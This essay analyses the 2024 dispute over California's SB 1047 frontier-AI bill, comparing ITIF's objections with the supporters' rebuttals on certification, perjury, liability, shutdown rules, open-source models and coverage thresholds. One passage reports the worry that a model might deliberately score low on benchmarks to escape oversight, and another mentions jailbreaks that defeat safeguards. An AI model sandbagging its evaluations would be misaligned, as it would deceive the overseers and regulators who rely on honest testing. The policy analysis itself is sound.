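# ITIF's Opposition to California's SB 1047 and the Supporters' Rebuttals (2024)

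## What SB 1047 required and what ITIF said about it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, publicly opposed the bill within two weeks of its introduction and welcomed the veto the same day. Supporters answered many of ITIF's objections, but they were replying to other critics who had also raised them.

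### The bill's aims and duties

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) opens with findings that AI could bring benefits, in medicine and wildfire forecasting for instance, but that future systems without proper human control could help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. Most of the duties that follow depend on the term "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, where the same act by a human would be a crime; and other harms of comparable severity. A model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have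 found in public sources.

Only developers of "covered models" had these safety duties. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps counted to measure computing) and that computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, became the responsible developer of the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds were very high at the time. A June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described the target as models so advanced that nobody yet knew of one.

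The bill required developers, before training such a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure they could carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy they controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how they would prevent critical harm, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether they had followed it. They had to publish it, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information. Before releasing the model or using it commercially, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident,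 such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to the state's Attorney General. The bill also barred them from silencing or punishing employees who took well-founded concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

The Attorney General could sue over violations. Civil penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, or about $10 million for a model just over the bill's cost threshold, and at 30 percent for later ones. They applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. According to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a court could order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk before either occurred. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who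 bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and it planned a public cluster, CalCompute, which the legislature had not yet funded.

### How the text changed

The bill that reached Newsom differed a good deal from the one Wiener introduced on February 7. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, lists twelve texts: the original, ten amended versions and the enrolled bill. The Senate passed an earlier version on May 21 by 32 votes to 1.

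In the spring, a developer could avoid most of SB 1047's duties by certifying that a model was harmless. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 text, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to enable the kinds of disaster the bill covered. The developer then certified this, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer who could not do so had to adopt the full list of safeguards. By May this provision was called the "limited duty exemption", and in June the Assembly's privacy committee removed it.

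The definition of a covered model also changed. The March text set no minimum cost and covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained on 10^26 FLOP. By mid-June, amendments had removed the performance clause and added the $100 million minimum.

The heaviest revision came on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 with amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a board of nine. They also removed the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger. Finally, they replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with one of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence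 law, which is based on what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation.

Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would have regulated, had asked for some of these amendments. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, attributed many of the last ones to the company in his *Guide to SB 1047*. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a defense of the bill that Brookings published in late September, attributed the limit on enforcement before harm occurs to Anthropic and said it weakened the bill significantly. Brookings slightly overstated that limit by saying that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text requires harm or imminent danger for civil penalties but not for injunctions. Anthropic later gave the bill what Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, called "measured support".

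The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the vote that day as 49 to 15, but the official tally is 48 to 16, a difference consistent with one member switching sides. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9. The bill went to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

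A complaint about perjury or the Frontier Model Division could therefore be accurate in June but out of date in September, so the date of each criticism matters.

### ITIF's record

Two people spoke for ITIF on SB 1047. Hodan Omaar wrote its one detailed analysis of the bill. Daniel Castro, an ITIF vice president and director of its Center for Data Innovation, signed two group letters and issued the statement on the veto.

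| Date (2024) | Document | Who wrote or signed it | Text of the bill at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Article on the bill | Omaar | As introduced, February 7 |
| June 14 | Coalition letter to Wiener and the legislature | Castro, with nine others | As amended June 5 |
| By September 16 | Open letter asking Newsom for a veto | Castro, among 228 signatories | Final text |
| September 29 | Statement on the veto | Castro | Final text |

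ITIF published Omaar's article, *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, thirteen days after the bill was introduced. She argued that the bill gave developers two bad options. They could certify before training that a model would not be dangerous, or submit to a nine-step regime that she thought no developer could follow in practice. She also found part of the definition of a covered model unintelligible, warned that companies might leave the state, and argued that national standards would work better. She acknowledged that some might call her account of the guidance developers had to follow "a pessimistic interpretation".

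She was an early critic of the bill. Mowshowitz recalled in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*, that the bill drew little attention until a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack some time later. When the Senate Judiciary Committee summed up the opposition for its April 2 hearing, it named only a coalition of industry associations and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group.

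The International Center for Law & Economics published the June letter with ten signatures. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, signed first, and Castro signed fifth, as director of the Center for Data Innovation. ALEC Action (2024), a free-market advocacy group whose chief executive also signed, dates the letter to June 14. The order of names suggests that Chilson led the effort, but no record shows who drafted the text, so Castro is known only to have endorsed its arguments. The signatories listed four concerns, about the limited duty exemption, the cost of compliance, the definition of a covered model, and open-source AI (models whose weights anyone may download and alter). They asked legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. Four days after the letter, the Assembly's privacy committee took up amendments that removed the exemption, the first item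 on their list.

On August 27, a different coalition asked Newsom for a veto. Eight organizations signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), but neither ITIF nor its center was among them. Castro did sign the *Open Letter* that followed in September. Three computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, head its list of names; Chilson is 84th and Castro 90th. In a few short paragraphs, the signatories predicted that the bill would stifle open-source development and chill investment, but they cited no particular clause. The letter adds almost nothing to Omaar's earlier arguments, but Castro's signature shows that the August amendments had not won him over, since he was now asking for a veto of the amended bill.

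On September 29 ITIF published Castro's response to the veto. He called it the right decision and said the bill's safety measures lacked a foundation in evidence. He preferred the narrower laws on deepfakes and digital likenesses that Newsom had signed that month. But he disagreed with Newsom's openness to a California-only approach and wanted Congress to rule it out through preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject.

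The statement refers readers to an article by the Center for Data Innovation for the detailed argument. The article is presumably Omaar's, because no other 2024 ITIF analysis of the bill has surfaced. If so, ITIF was still relying on a reading of the February text after ten rounds of amendment, and it never published a comparable critique of the bill Newsom vetoed.

### The supporters and the people they answered

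Wiener answered much of the criticism himself. On July 1 he replied to two of the bill's fiercest critics, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a letter posted on the supporters' website SafeSecureAI (2024). He told them that the bill came out of hundreds of conversations with experts, including critics. On August 11 he sent *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (SafeSecureAI, 2024) to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California who opposed the bill. He usually described the bill as "light touch", arguing that it wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do. ITIF, introducing Castro's statement, called the bill the most stringent AI regulation in the nation.

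Three organizations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin worked; Economic Security California Action; and the youth-led group Encode Justice. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice argued for the bill in an August opinion piece for the news site CalMatters, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation* (2024).

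Mowshowitz had no formal role, but he wrote the longest replies to critics. His first post, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, published in February, answered the policy writer Dean Ball, who had called the bill an effort to strangle AI. His *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), published on May 2, addressed every objection he had collected. The *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) came out on August 20, just after the big amendments, and the Future of Life Institute recommended it to journalists as further reading.

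He supported the bill but asked for several changes in the *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*. He wanted responsibility to pass to anyone who retrains a model on a large enough scale, and the $500 million threshold to rise with inflation, among other changes. The final text includes both of these.

No known reply from these supporters names ITIF, Omaar or Castro. ITIF was one of the less vocal members of a broad opposition. Kohler lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi among the opponents. When Brookings corrected false claims about the bill, it took its examples from Li, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress.

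The closest thing to a direct exchange was between Mowshowitz and Chilson, whom Mowshowitz answered by name in the May post, six weeks before Chilson and Castro signed the same letter. They disagreed about the clause that extended the bill to models of similar performance. Omaar had found an earlier wording of this clause unintelligible. Chilson thought it was anticompetitive, because a small developer who matched the big companies' results cheaply would face the same compliance costs. Mowshowitz replied that the clause was needed because a model's danger depends on what it can do, and 10^26 FLOP was only the best available proxy for that, though he too wanted the wording tightened. By June the clause was gone, and the letter that Chilson and Castro signed made nearly the opposite complaint, that a competitor could now train an equivalent model more cheaply six months later and face no regulation.

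## Certification and liability for harm

In February, Omaar objected mainly to the choice between certifying a model as harmless before training and taking nine safety steps. Supporters defended both options, but some shared her doubts about predicting a model's dangers.

### The two routes

Under the bill as introduced, a developer who took the first route made a "positive safety determination". It had to reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one, even after later modification. A developer could qualify by determining that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had such a determination, or than one outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The marked-up text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that legislators renamed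 the determination the "limited duty exemption" in April.

Before training a model, a developer that could not certify had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and implement "all covered guidance". It also had to write a safety and security protocol, carry it out, give the Division a copy, review it every year and send in any changes. It had to hold off training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.

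Omaar left out a provision that joined the two routes. A developer that took the nine steps could train the model, test it, and certify it afterwards. A developer that still could not certify the model could release it with reasonable safeguards, provided no unreasonable risk remained, so the certificate was optional. Mowshowitz wrote in *Asterisk* that developers could apply for the exemption if they did not want to meet the other requirements, and in his May answers to critics he wrote that nobody was ever forced to seek it.

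Mowshowitz had made a similar point in February against Dean Ball, who had said that the bill imposed the precautionary principle before training. Ball (2024), in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, replied by quoting the list of nine steps. Ball was right that these applied before training. A developer could train a model without certifying it, but only after taking on all nine steps.

### Predicting what a model can do

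Omaar argued that developers could not know a model's abilities in advance, quoting an academic paper on regulating frontier models that called those abilities "very difficult to predict". Mowshowitz largely agreed, writing in his February post that if a model is worth training, its developer probably cannot know beforehand that it is safe. But he worried that the certificate was too easy to get. A developer could hold down a model's benchmark scores by leaving out relevant training data, or compare it with an older model whose maker had inflated its scores, and the model itself might deliberately score low.

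The California Chamber of Commerce went further than Omaar and claimed that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22". Developers had to train a model to find out whether it qualified for the exemption, the Chamber argued, but could not train it until they had decided whether it did. The Chamber overlooked the nine-step route. Still, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the argument in its June analysis and agreed that the timing was confusing, because developers had to assess a model "before it exists". The committee also objected that it made little sense to exempt some large models completely when the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky.

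The committee therefore removed the exemption, which was almost certainly not the solution ITIF wanted. Developers no longer had to predict a model's capabilities, but they could also no longer be exempted from the bill's safeguards.

Scott Alexander, in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), supported the bill but thought the ninth step made less sense than the other rules. A developer can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, he wrote, but this step seemed to require knowing about them before training, and he asked for clarification. The final text prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but no longer prohibited training one.

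The June letter that Castro signed made a stronger objection, claiming that the exemption would make developers "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. By then the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", a term that Mowshowitz said came from auditing and did not mean proof. Alexander took it to mean roughly the kind of testing that the leading companies already did. According to Brookings, the bill eventually stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The letter therefore overstated what developers had to show, and also treated an optional exemption as a requirement.

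Mowshowitz accepted that reasonable assurance was hard to give. Nobody knew how to prevent jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, so he said developers should assume that users would get past the safeguards. He thought he could give reasonable assurance for GPT-4 and the other public models of the time, but that this would become impossible as models improved. He argued that developers should then change what they do, perhaps by restricting access to a model or not releasing it. Omaar thought the bill was at fault if developers could not meet its standard, while Mowshowitz took a developer's failure to meet it as a warning about the model.

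### Covered guidance

Omaar's objection to "all covered guidance" was stronger. The February definition included applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Frontier Model Division, applicable standards from standards bodies, and the practices of comparable developers. It also included any safety standards "commonly or generally recognized" by relevant experts in universities and nonprofits. Developers on the nine-step route had to implement all of this, and the bill gave no rule for resolving conflicts between sources.

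Mowshowitz replied in February that the law would not make people obey every safety organization at once, and that only "applicable" standards counted. But the word "applicable" did not limit the bill's reference to academic and nonprofit experts. By May he acknowledged that the guidance was open-ended and there were good reasons to be wary of it, though he thought any sensible law needed some way to update its rules as models improved.

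Legislators narrowed the definition in the spring and removed it in June. The final text required developers only to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other reputable bodies. A group of House Democrats objected that developers would have to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2024) that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST guidance, and that NIST had published guidance in July.

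### Perjury and the felony claim

Omaar's most serious charge was that if other people used a model to cause harm in ways its developer could not have predicted, the Frontier Model Division "could seemingly hold [the developer] liable for a felony".

Under the February text, the Division could review reports, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General, but it could not prosecute anyone, and the lawsuits the bill provided for were civil. The only crime at issue was perjury in the developer's own certificate. As Brookings explained, a perjury conviction in California requires that a person willfully state as true something they know is false. A developer who honestly judged a model harmless but was wrong would not have committed perjury.

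Other critics made the same claim without Omaar's "seemingly". Ball wrote that any developer who was wrong about a model's safety risked four years in jail. He doubted that the clause would survive, however, because an uncertain claim about the future can hardly be knowingly false. Supporters gave a similar answer. When Y Combinator said that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, Wiener replied in his July 1 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Alexander, who is a doctor, pointed out that he signs medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to jail when a diagnosis is wrong.

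The bill also gave developers some protection against civil liability for honest mistakes. Under the February version, a mistaken safety determination put a developer in breach only if it was unreasonable, for example because the developer had overlooked a risk that a comparable company had already identified. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the March version also treated a developer who made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. Mowshowitz overstated this protection in May when he called good faith "a complete defense".

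He also argued that perjury was very rarely prosecuted, citing nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. This is weak evidence because lying on a California form would be a state crime, and his figure probably leaves out state cases, since he broke it down by federal court district.

Some objections to the perjury clause did not depend on the claim that it would jail people for honest mistakes. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Lengerich, a critic, said that perjury suits statements about the past but not forecasts about a general-purpose technology. *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz's August 2 reply to Wiener, developed this into a better argument than ITIF's. By then the clause covered an annual certificate in which a senior officer had to describe the critical harms that a model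 might reasonably cause. The firm accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But it argued that officers would still have to decide which remote risks to mention, and that their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates less informative.

Two weeks later, the clause had been removed. Brookings wrote that the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in official documents replaced it, and that the change might matter little because convictions were rare. It also reported a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the clause.

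### Reading a bill by its text

A disagreement about how to read legislation underlay these arguments. Mowshowitz complained in February that critics assumed the state enforces every law to the letter, which he wrote would put everyone in jail within the week.

Ball answered that he saw no practical way to judge a bill except by what its text would permit. He argued that officials do enforce some laws as written, such as the rules on building nuclear power plants. Where officials have discretion, he said, the outcome depends on who exercises it, and he expected AI to become more politically charged. He added that agencies had spent two decades stretching their legal powers, and that companies can go bankrupt while courts work out what a law means.

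Ball's approach is sensible for a new law with few precedents. It supports Omaar's complaint about covered guidance, because the text did require developers to implement all of it. But it does not support the critics' felony claim, because the bill punished perjury, which requires a deliberate lie.

### What the amendments changed

By September, most of the provisions that Omaar had criticized were gone or much weaker. The table compares the text she read with the one that reached Newsom.

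| Subject | February text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a model's danger | Before training, to qualify for the certificate; otherwise after training | Before release, using a testing procedure set out before training |
| Perjury | Applied to the safety certificate | Removed |
| Outside guidance | Implement all of it | Consider it |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
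| Fines | No harm required | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Steps before training | Nine, for developers who could not certify | Eight, for every developer of a covered model |

The amendments met Omaar's objections about prediction, perjury and covered guidance, but not her objection to the long list of duties. Every covered developer now had to fulfill those duties and undergo a yearly audit. Developers could still be liable in civil court for harm others caused with their models, but only if the developers' own failings had contributed to it.

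The fines were small compared with the harms the bill was meant to prevent. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the final text allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The February version based fines on all development costs except labor, so a developer who had spent another $50 million on data and equipment would have faced up to $15 million and $45 million. Damages could be much larger than the fines. If a violation led to $500 million of destruction, they could be 50 times the maximum fine for a first violation, and a court could add punitive damages.

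Wiener told Y Combinator in July that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. This made the bill sound narrower than it was, because until August the Attorney General could seek fines for poor safety practices alone.

Such a case would have been hard to win. Suppose a criminal used a covered model to plan a cyberattack on a power grid and caused $600 million of damage. To win a fine for lack of reasonable care, the Attorney General would first have to show that the developer had a duty to prevent this kind of harm. That would mean proving that the model gave precise instructions for the attack, which an ordinary person could not reasonably have found in public sources. The Attorney General would then have to show that the developer had not taken reasonable care over its safeguards, and that this failure caused the damage.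 The court would consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, with no single factor being decisive.

### Whether reasonable care was too vague

Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" left one serious dispute about liability. Shortly before the change, Andreessen Horowitz had complained that developers and auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. That complaint applies equally to reasonable care, since a court would have few established practices to judge a developer against.

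Supporters answered that developers already had to take reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Brookings thought the amended bill was probably less rigorous about safety but gave more legal certainty, because courts had applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years. Mowshowitz argued in his August guide that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would be sued under current law and would probably lose.

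The supporters have the better argument about the reasonable care standard. If reasonable care is too vague for AI, it is just as vague without SB 1047, and the bill at least listed what a court should consider. But the bill went beyond restating negligence law by adding fines, audits, published protocols and court orders before any harm had occurred. It also voided contract terms that shifted liability for violations onto customers. That change mattered because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out.

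The vagueness could also have helped developers. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, supported the bill but thought its liability rules were too weak. He argued that if nobody had thought of a better safety method when a developer released its model, the Attorney General would struggle to prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate. He was writing in May about reasonable assurance, but his argument also applies to the standard that replaced it. Weil preferred strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their models cause even if they were careful, and he wanted developers of potentially hazardous models to carry insurance. He also thought fines should depend on the risk a model created rather than its training cost, which might be a poor measure of that risk.

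## Open-source models, coverage and cost

The June letter that Castro signed acknowledged that SB 1047 "would not ban any existing open-source model" but claimed that the bill amounted to "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The signatories blamed the combination of precautionary rules with civil and criminal liability. They warned that safety research would suffer too, because researchers rely on open models to study how AI systems work. Omaar had not mentioned open source in February.

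This claim rests on the facts that a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them or switch off other people's copies, and that anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them for harmful purposes. According to Brookings, stripping the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 took less than $2.50 and 45 minutes' work. A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw or repair a model after release.

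### The shutdown rule

Omaar wrote that developers on the nine-step route would need to be able to shut down a model, "including all copies and derivatives". She left out the words that followed in the February text, which limited the duty to computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". But the text did not specify which person, and it defined "person" to include any individual or company, so the duty could still cover every downloaded copy.

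Mowshowitz argued in his May *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that if the drafters had meant every running copy, they would not have mentioned custody or control. His reading is more sensible, since Omaar's makes the phrase redundant. Still, a company deciding whether to publish its weights could not have been sure that a court would agree with him. Omaar's reading was defensible in February, though she should have mentioned the limit to copies in the developer's custody or control.

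Legislators settled the point in the June 5 text, which covered only devices held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded models supplied under a license that the owner grants to anyone without negotiation, as is usual for open-source licenses. So Omaar's reading was already out of date when Castro signed the letter nine days later.

The next rewrite, on June 20, revived some of the doubt. It dropped the license exception and required developers to be able to stop three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The second item wasn't limited to models the developer controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had proposed the wording, assured the open-source community that developers needed a shutdown capability only for models "they themselves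 control". Fei-Fei Li still said that this "kill switch" would kill open-source AI.

Brookings thought it unclear whether Li had misrepresented the bill. The June 20 text classified unmodified copies as derivatives, which suggested that downloaded copies were exempt, but "a covered model" could also be read to include them. Brookings was wrong that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control, because the texts from February to May referred only to "a person".

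The August amendments added "controlled by a developer" to the second item. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the first version after the Appropriations Committee's vote to August 19, and Mowshowitz quoted the new wording in his guide the next day. Contrary to critics, he thought the clause gave open models a special exemption from an important safety rule. If a published model proved dangerous, its developer would have no duty or ability to stop the copies.

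Cloud companies could have shut down some copies of open-source models. The bill's final text required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to shut down a customer's models if that customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model, but this requirement did not apply to copies on private machines.

### Models that other people retrain

A more serious flaw was that the February text set no limit on how much retraining a model's original developer had to answer for. It defined a "derivative model" as any copy of a model, modified or not, unless someone had trained it "entirely independently". Most duties fell on the original developer, who also had to allow for dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

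Mowshowitz conceded this in May and illustrated it with an imaginary company, Acme. In his example, Acme downloads Meta's largest Llama 3 model and trains it with a further 10^27 FLOP, ten times the bill's threshold for a new model. Meta, not Acme, would be responsible for the result, even though Acme had done most of the work. Mowshowitz said this was a loophole as well as an injustice, because a company could avoid the bill's duties by starting from somebody else's model. He also passed on one critic's argument that a developer could not safely publish even untrained weights. He expected regulators and courts to reject such absurd results, but saw no reason to rely on that.

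He suggested that responsibility should pass to the new developer once retraining used 25 percent of the original computing or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was less. The June 5 text adopted the 25 percent rule, and the June 20 text replaced it with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The June letter therefore objected to a flaw that the bill no longer had in its original form.

The Assembly's privacy committee doubted that the fixed threshold solved the problem. The original developer of a model trained on 10^26 FLOP was still responsible for retraining that used almost a third as much computing power. For comparison, the committee cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens. That is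 about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that developers could guarantee safety across such a wide range of retraining. Its amendments let regulators revise the threshold from 2027.

In August legislators added a minimum cost of $10 million, and a fine-tuner had to pass both thresholds to become responsible. Suppose computing costs $1 for every 10^18 FLOP, the price at which a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million:

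- A hobbyist who spends $50,000 on fine-tuning buys 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one six-hundredth of the threshold. The original developer remains responsible.
- A startup that spends $20 million buys 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It passes the cost threshold but not the computing threshold, so the original developer is still responsible.
- A company that spends $40 million buys 4 × 10^25 FLOP and passes both. It takes over responsibility for the new model.

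The hobbyist's result depends on what the drafters evidently intended. Read literally, the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left the hobbyist's model outside the law. Supporters read it differently. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* said that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations, and Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer remained responsible for models fine-tuned for less than that.

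### Whether developers would stop releasing open models

The final rule still made developers of open models responsible for cheap modifications, which are the most likely to remove safeguards. Mowshowitz replied that this mattered only if releasing the model was negligent, because a developer would be liable only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled a catastrophe. A criminal's use of the model would not be enough. If the bill hampered open models more than closed ones, he wrote, that would be "exactly because and to the extent that open models are differentially dangerous".

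In May he had already accepted that the bill might impose "a de facto cap" on the abilities of open models, at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models with better safeguards went further. He and the letter's signatories agreed that the law could stop some open releases, but he thought it should do so if the developer could find no reasonably safe way to release the model.

The signatories predicted that open models near the 2024 frontier would be phased out, but another of their objections undermines this prediction. They complained that falling computing prices would soon take models out of the bill's scope. If so, an open model as capable as the best of 2024 would soon cost less than $100 million to train, and its developer would have no duties under the bill. The bill would put pressure on open models that kept up with the most expensive closed ones. Meta was the company most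 likely to build such open models.

Mowshowitz's reply does not address lawful releases that developers decide against for fear of liability. A developer has to decide before any court has ruled on what reasonable care means for open weights, and it cannot withdraw the weights once it has published them. It also bears the liability, while much of the benefit goes to others. Its lawyers might well advise against publishing a model that a court would later have found acceptable, and startups and researchers who had planned to build on that model would lose it too.

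Supporters could answer that negligence law already creates this risk. Brookings argued that the bill's effect on open releases mattered only to the extent that similar standards did not already apply. Yet Mowshowitz himself expected the published safety plans and audits to help victims find out whether a developer had been careful, and the Attorney General's new powers to make careless developers more likely to be held liable. Those are good reasons to support the bill, but they also give a cautious company more reason to keep its weights private. Neither he nor the signatories estimated how many releases this would prevent.

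### Which models the bill covered

Omaar was right about the definition of a covered model. The February text included any model that fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability". It named no benchmark or threshold and did not explain how to judge similarity.

Legislators had removed this clause by April. The April 8 text covered models trained with enough computing power to match the performance that 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2024, as measured by benchmarks commonly used for the most advanced models. Chilson called this version anticompetitive.

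Mowshowitz answered that the clause was based on overall performance, so a model that excelled on one benchmark would not qualify. He admitted that regulation might help established companies somewhat, but expected the costs to be a small fraction of the cost of training such a model. He also wrote that the clause would cover more models as training methods improved, and that by 2027 smaller models might be good enough to bring in many more companies. He was willing to accept this, but it fits poorly with the assurance that the bill concerned only a few very large companies, and Chilson had the stronger argument on this point.

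The June 5 text replaced the clause with a minimum cost of $100 million. The table shows how this change fitted with the others.

| Text | What made a newly trained model covered | Copies a developer had to be able to shut down | When a fine-tuner became responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance or capability | Those held by "a person" | Never |
| April 8 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or computing enough for similar performance | Those held by "a person" | Never |
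| June 5 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Those held by the developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licenses | Above 25 percent of the original computing |
| July 3 | Same | Unclear for released models | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Final | Same | Those the developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the cost exceeds $10 million |

The letter's signatories were right that the new minimum would treat identical models differently. If a company trains a model on 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at $1 per 10^18, it spends $110 million and the model is covered. Six months later, the price has fallen by 15 percent and a rival trains an identical model for $93.5 million. The rival has no duties, but the first company must keep up its audits and reports for as long as its model remains in use.

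However, the anomaly is limited to models near the cost threshold. If the first model had cost $200 million, prices would have had to halve before an equivalent model escaped coverage. The signatories also overstated the problem when they wrote that the first company would "be regulated in perpetuity". The duties applied to individual models, so the company could train its next model at the lower price and have no duties for that one.

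The gap is a bigger problem for the bill's safety aims than for competition. A model that is dangerous when it costs $110 million is just as dangerous when it costs $93.5 million. The Assembly's privacy committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to pass another law if models of this size became cheap and proved harmful. Legislators had replaced a definition based on a model's abilities with one that developers could apply easily and that spared smaller companies.

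The signatories also complained that the cost of a training run is hard to determine. The June 5 text partly addressed this by counting only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices as the developer "reasonably assessed" them.

Few companies would have met the test at first. In June the privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the required computing. Regulators could change the FLOP thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. Mowshowitz concluded that regulators could not meaningfully extend the law to smaller developers. This was certain for models costing less than $100 million, but for more expensive ones it depended on his forecast that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. If it still cost more, regulators could lower the FLOP threshold to cover a model that cost over $100 million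 but used fewer than 10^26 FLOP.

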